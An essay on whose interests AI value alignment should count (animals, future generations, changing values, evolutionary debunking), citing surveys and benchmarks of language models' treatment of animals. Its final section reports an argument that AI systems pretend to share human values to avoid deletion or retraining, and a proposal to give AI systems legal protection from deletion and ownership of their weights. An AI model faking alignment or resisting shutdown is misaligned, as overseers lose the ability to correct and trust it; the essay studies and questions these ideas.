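AI systems will affect both. Suppose the hospital's software also orders food for the wards, and can buy eggs from caged hens or more expensive eggs from hens that go outdoors. A survey could collect the opinions of patients, staff and taxpayers, but the hens have the most at stake. Such choices affect a vast number of animals. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 70 billion farm animals slaughtered each year. Leaving animals out is a decision about standing (whose values or interests count), and more accurate measurement can't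 reverse it.

Scientists can find evidence of a hen's preferences, for instance by measuring how hard she will push against a weighted door to reach a nest. But pushing the door doesn't show that she believes anything is morally right, and it isn't consent to life on a farm. Developers can therefore either rely on what people think about animals or include animals' interests separately in the system's goals.

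### Moret's case for including animals directly

The philosopher Adrià Moret defends the second option in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He starts from CEV, under which an AI system would act on what humanity would want after learning more and reflecting longer. The standard version extrapolates only the wishes of living humans, while Moret's version, sentientist CEV, covers every being that can have good or bad experiences, including future beings. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, because excluding it risks harming it.

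In his main argument, Moret compares the human-only version to a system that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only the wishes of men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might care about everyone else equally, but few people would want to rely on that, because their interests would count only as far as the chief executive came to care about them. Moret thinks animals would be in an even worse position, because people tend to care most about those who resemble them, and already cause animals immense suffering for the sake of taste.

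Moret is most concerned about suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation that disregarded animals could spread wildlife to other planets or run vast numbers of simulated minds that suffer. Digital minds might be easy to copy, wild animals reproduce on their own, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether either is suffering. These scenarios are speculative, but Moret thinks they would be so bad that even a small chance of them matters.

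The comparison with men is persuasive about the danger of relying on other people's goodwill, but it makes including animals look easier than it is. Women can report their own values, whereas the system would have to work out what a squirrel would want if it could reflect, and Moret admits that nobody knows what the result would look like. Yudkowsky has objected that people might dislike the consequences of including animals, since predators, for example, want to hunt. Moret replies that their prey's wish not to suffer would outweigh this.

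The effect of including animals would depend on how the system weighs one being against another. If every animal counted as much as a person, chickens alone would count about three times as much as all of humanity. If chickens counted for less, somebody would have to choose the weights, and taking them from data on human agreement would again let human views decide how much animals count.

Moret doubts whether anyone should try to build his version. A nearly correct system might create huge numbers of digital minds and misjudge their suffering. Campaigning for the idea could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. His argument shows at most that including animals would be better if it worked.

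### Whether human values already cover animals

Moret discusses a simpler answer from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is that people already care about animals, so a system that learned human preferences would learn this concern too. If the system cared about animals directly, it would care about them more than people do, which Russell thinks would be hard to justify.

Surveys support the claim that people care, but they also show the limits of that concern. *Moral Convictions and Meat Consumption* compared four outlooks on animals among consumers of pork in three countries. Roughly, the animal protection outlook accepts using animals if people treat them well, while the animal rights outlook opposes using them. The anthropocentric outlook puts humans first, and the lay utilitarian one accepts harm to animals if the benefits are large enough. The average scores were:

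| Outlook | Denmark | Germany | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal protection | 69.5 | 57.7 | 65.5 |
| Animal rights | 40.8 | 47.6 | 40.4 |
| Anthropocentric | 47.0 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| Lay utilitarian | 38.3 | 28.8 | 34.5 |

A network used to find a shared value in these data would pick animal protection, which came first in all three countries. A system that acted on this value might buy the more expensive eggs, but it would not rule out farming hens. The animal rights scores would presumably be higher in a sample that included vegetarians.

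Some of the concern about animal welfare that surveys record may be concern about food. In eight European Union countries, *Should Animal Welfare Regulations Be More Restrictive?* found more concern about animal welfare among people answering as consumers than among those answering as citizens. It attributes the difference to consumers' interest in the quality and safety of food. A network that treated all of this concern as compassion would overestimate how much these people care about animals.

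The weight that animals receive also depends on whose views the developers include. *Animal Welfare Attitudes* reviews research which found that women in many countries express more concern for animals than men do. A dataset with too many men would therefore give too little weight to animals as well as to women's views.

Russell is right that human values include concern for animals, although the figures above come only from Europe. Most Europeans in the data seem to want animals to have better lives on farms. A defender of the approach could say that a system acting on human values should do no more than that. Such a system would be faithful to the people in the data, but it wouldn't answer Moret's objection that the animals' treatment shouldn't depend entirely on those people.

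### How language models treat animals

The network would probably start from an existing language model, so it matters how such models judge the treatment of animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements that express speciesism, or discrimination by species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They rated using animals for fur as wrong more often than using them for meat (49% against 28%), much as people in Western countries do.

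The researchers treat the low rate of condemnation as a bias, but it could count as a success by the proposal's standard, since most people see nothing wrong with leather or meat. A model that condemned all 1,003 statements would represent animals better, but it would reflect most people's views less accurately.

The models' answers also differed from public opinion. In another part of the study, seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale of speciesist attitudes, compared with about 3.6 for a sample of Americans. In a dilemma about two sinking boats, though, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults or children did. If a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models had no preference between them, while people preferred the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest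 that the models may give mental ability more weight than species, but the question drew attention to ability, which may have prompted this result.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what ten models do when nobody mentions animal welfare. The models booked activities for tourists. For a customer who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, for instance, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. Picking at random would avoid exploiting animals 65% of the time. The best model avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two 19%. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cared about animals, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

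Random choice is a harsh baseline, because the researchers designed the test so that the harmful activity matched each request most closely. A model may have booked the bullfight because it best fit what the customer asked for. But an agent acting for people will often face this situation, since few customers think to mention animal welfare.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use extra fuel to spare animals. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel. Each tractor might start with about 200. The models were told that their team's score would depend partly on its morality, which was left undefined. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 0.4% of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini killed 98.8%. All nine models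 avoided nearly all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they evidently understood the controls.

When the researchers removed the references to morality, all six reasoning models they tested this way killed more than 84% of the animals. With the references left in, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 4% to 39%. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were protecting the farmer's property.

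These results weaken Russell's reply in practice. The models had learned about concern for animals, but whether they acted on it depended heavily on their instructions. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports a stronger criticism by Tse and colleagues, who argue that the main alignment methods take no account of animals at all. That seems too strong a description of the results, since people's ratings and written principles can include concern for animals. But a hospital that wanted its software to consider hens would be unwise to assume the software had learned to do so from human data.

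### Consent from people who do not exist yet

Future people will at least be able to speak for themselves one day. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that it is confused to claim they would consent to a decision made now. He was writing about genetic changes that descendants inherit, but most of his argument applies to any decision with distant effects, and so to the claim that future people would agree to values that nearly everyone shares now.

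People who don't exist yet can't consent now, and Gunderson thinks it also makes no sense to say they are failing to consent. Their later approval wouldn't be consent, because consent has to come before the act it permits. If someone steals a bicycle and the owner later decides not to mind, the owner has forgiven the theft, but the bicycle was still stolen.

Gunderson thinks hypothetical consent doesn't solve the problem either. Doctors can reasonably guess that an unconscious patient would want treatment because they know something about her, or at least about her culture, but nobody knows what the culture of 2150 will be. A proxy who consents on someone's behalf needs the same knowledge. Some philosophers would presume consent to things that are useful whatever a person values, such as intelligence, but he replies that we can always imagine someone who would refuse even these.

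This last reply would also count against treating unconscious patients, since it is possible to imagine one who would refuse. Yet Gunderson accepts that doctors can reasonably predict what most patients would want. People in 2150 will almost certainly want clean water and freedom from torture. It is harder to predict their views on the disputed questions that an AI system has to settle, such as whether a hospital should tell a patient or her family first.

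Gunderson's argument also counts against some critics of AI. If future people can neither give nor withhold consent, their lack of consent is no reason to forbid a system. He points out that it would be absurd to refuse to prevent a fatal inherited disease because the child hadn't consented. He recommends asking what is in future people's interests and protecting their ability to reason and act morally, whatever they turn out to value.

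A person can't return the genes they were born with, but people in 2150 could vote to change or switch off an AI system they inherited. Their consent would not make earlier decisions permissible, but it could authorise the system from then on. Developers can preserve that option only if they build systems that people can still replace after depending on them for decades.

### Present choices decide who will exist

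Predicting future consent also faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Derek Parfit gave its best-known statement in 1984. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, somebody else would have been born. A policy that changes where people work and whom they meet will therefore eventually change who exists.

Suppose a government can let an AI system manage its forests for quick profit or for conservation. After 150 years, the same number of people would be alive under either policy, but they would be entirely different people. Their average quality of life would be 50 under the profit policy and 80 under conservation, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living.

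If asked, most people born under the profit policy might well say they would have consented to it, because they are glad to be alive and would never have existed under conservation. The people born under conservation would approve of conservation for the same reason. Each policy would have the consent of the people born under it, so predicted consent couldn't help the government choose between the two.

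Most people still think the profit policy is worse. Parfit explained this by arguing that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. If the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one in which people have a lower quality of life. This principle is plausible, but it judges the policies by their results and does not involve consent.

In an extreme case Moret describes, an AI system that had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. He therefore wants the system to act on the wishes of the beings that exist at each moment, and to include new beings as they appear. This prevents that strategy, but until people are born, their interests count only as much as the living care about them. Moret finds the same weakness in the human-only version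 of CEV.

### Speaking for those who cannot speak

Institutions can appoint people to represent absent parties. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. Researchers could similarly ask survey respondents to answer on behalf of people in 2150. This assumes that the living can imagine what later generations will want. Respondents may set aside their own short-term interests, but they still bring their present values. A network trained on their answers would therefore learn how people today picture the future.

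A guardian has a more definite task, because it needs to predict only what would be good for people, not what they will say. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but can't veto them. This approach fits Gunderson's advice to consider interests directly, and it could work for animals too. A vet can often tell that a hen is in pain, but nobody can examine a person who doesn't exist yet, so a guardian for future people must assume that some things are good for them whatever they come to value. That assumption is safe for a breathable atmosphere but much less safe for a particular view of family duty.

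Rawls proposed a principle for future generations instead of a representative. The parties behind his veil of ignorance don't know which generation they belong to. In his later work, they choose a rate of saving they would want every earlier generation to have followed. This just savings principle requires each generation to pass on enough for its successors to establish and maintain just institutions, and it lets people stop saving once those institutions are secure.

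Rawls's principle assumes that future people will have an interest in just institutions, but it doesn't require anyone to guess their other values. Applied to AI, it would mean leaving future people courts, elections and technical knowledge good enough for them to revise what they inherit. It doesn't cover the hen, however, because Rawls left animals outside his theory of justice.

### Values fixed at one date

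Even people who can answer a survey may later change their minds. Gallup, the American polling company, has asked people in the United States about interracial marriage since 1958, with some changes in wording:

| Year | Approved of interracial marriage |
| --- | --- |
| 1958 | 4% |
| 1968 | 20% |
| 1997 | 64% |
| 2021 | 94% |

An accurate network trained on the 1958 answers would have predicted almost no support for interracial marriage. A housing system that acted on this prediction might have turned interracial couples away, and its operators could truthfully have said that it reflected nearly everyone's values.

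The US Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967, when most Americans still disapproved of such marriages. An institution bound to act on majority opinion would have kept the bans. The example shows that a view may not last even if nearly everyone surveyed holds it, but it concerns only one country, and a value with support in every culture might not change as much.

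Developers could repeat the survey every few years and retrain the system. This would help, but the system might influence the next answers. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that language models can entrench the attitudes they reproduce, because people use them to learn and make decisions. If a system helped people raise their children for 20 years, a new survey would partly measure the system's effects.

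Moret sees extrapolation as a way to avoid locking in present values, since it looks for what people would think after reflecting. He thinks it would have been tragic if an ancient civilisation had imposed its values on everyone who came later. A simpler safeguard would be an expiry date, after which a system would lose its authority unless people approved its values again. This would also give those born in the meantime a chance to consent.

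*The developmental origins of moral concern* describes how the range of beings that people care about has widened over the long term, and faster in recent centuries. If this continues, people in 2150 may think of caged hens much as Americans now think of the answers from 1958. They may instead decide that concern for hens was a mistake. Either way, they would need systems that still let them act on their conclusion.

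### Evolution as a reason for doubt

Some values may never change because evolution built them into human psychology. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why this origin could be a reason to trust those values less. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have caused it whether or not it was true.

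Evolutionary debunking arguments rest on the claim that natural selection shaped our values and favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally correct. Global versions cover all moral values, while local versions cover only some, such as the desire for revenge or the belief that humans matter more than animals.

Agreement across cultures can't answer this objection, because if everyone had taken the same pill, everyone would agree about baobab trees. The theory behind the seven cooperative values even gives the debunker some support. It explains why people everywhere admire loyalty and bravery by the benefits of cooperating, and that explanation works just as well if loyalty has no deeper moral importance.

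Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some philosophers reject them because the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. Others avoid the problem by holding that moral facts depend on human attitudes, so evolution helped create those facts instead of hiding them. Dale and Saad reply that even on this view, a value's evolutionary origin counts against it if people would give up the value once they learned where it came from.

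Local arguments are more plausible than global ones and matter more here. Dale and Saad cite the philosopher François Jaquet, who argues that prejudice against other species comes from a tribal tendency to favour one's own group. If he is right, developers have a reason to respect animals whatever the surveys show. Dale and Saad suggest that a bias against digital minds could similarly come from the opportunities for cooperation that our ancestors happened to have.

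A defender could reply that the proposal relies on consent, so the values don't have to be correct. A patient's permission for an operation is valid even if her wish to live is a product of evolution. This is a good reply for people who can consent, but it doesn't cover hens, which can't, or people living in 2150, who haven't had the chance. To justify how a system treats them, its developers would have to argue that its values are right, and agreement among living humans is weak evidence of that.

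### AI systems as parties to the agreement

AI systems might themselves have interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that if they do, aligning them may wrong them, for example through deception, confinement or something like brainwashing. It argues that a non-negligible chance that they have interests is enough to require precautions, though it doesn't claim that current systems do.

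In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" with AI systems as parties. The contract would make it a crime to delete a qualifying system, and would give the system ownership of its weights and the computing power it needs. She sets aside whether AI systems are conscious. She argues that systems capable of acting for reasons will pretend to share human values if the alternative is deletion or retraining, so a bargain that benefits both sides would be more stable than control.

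An AI system, unlike an animal, can say that it agrees. But its developers trained it to produce its answers, so its agreement might show only what they rewarded. It can also make copies of itself, and a rule that counted every copy would let it quickly outvote humanity. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count copies and which systems would qualify.

She argues that humans should accept the contract partly because a superintelligent system could otherwise destroy them. Neither hens nor people born in 2150 can threaten anyone, so a contract based on this motive would give nobody a reason to include them.
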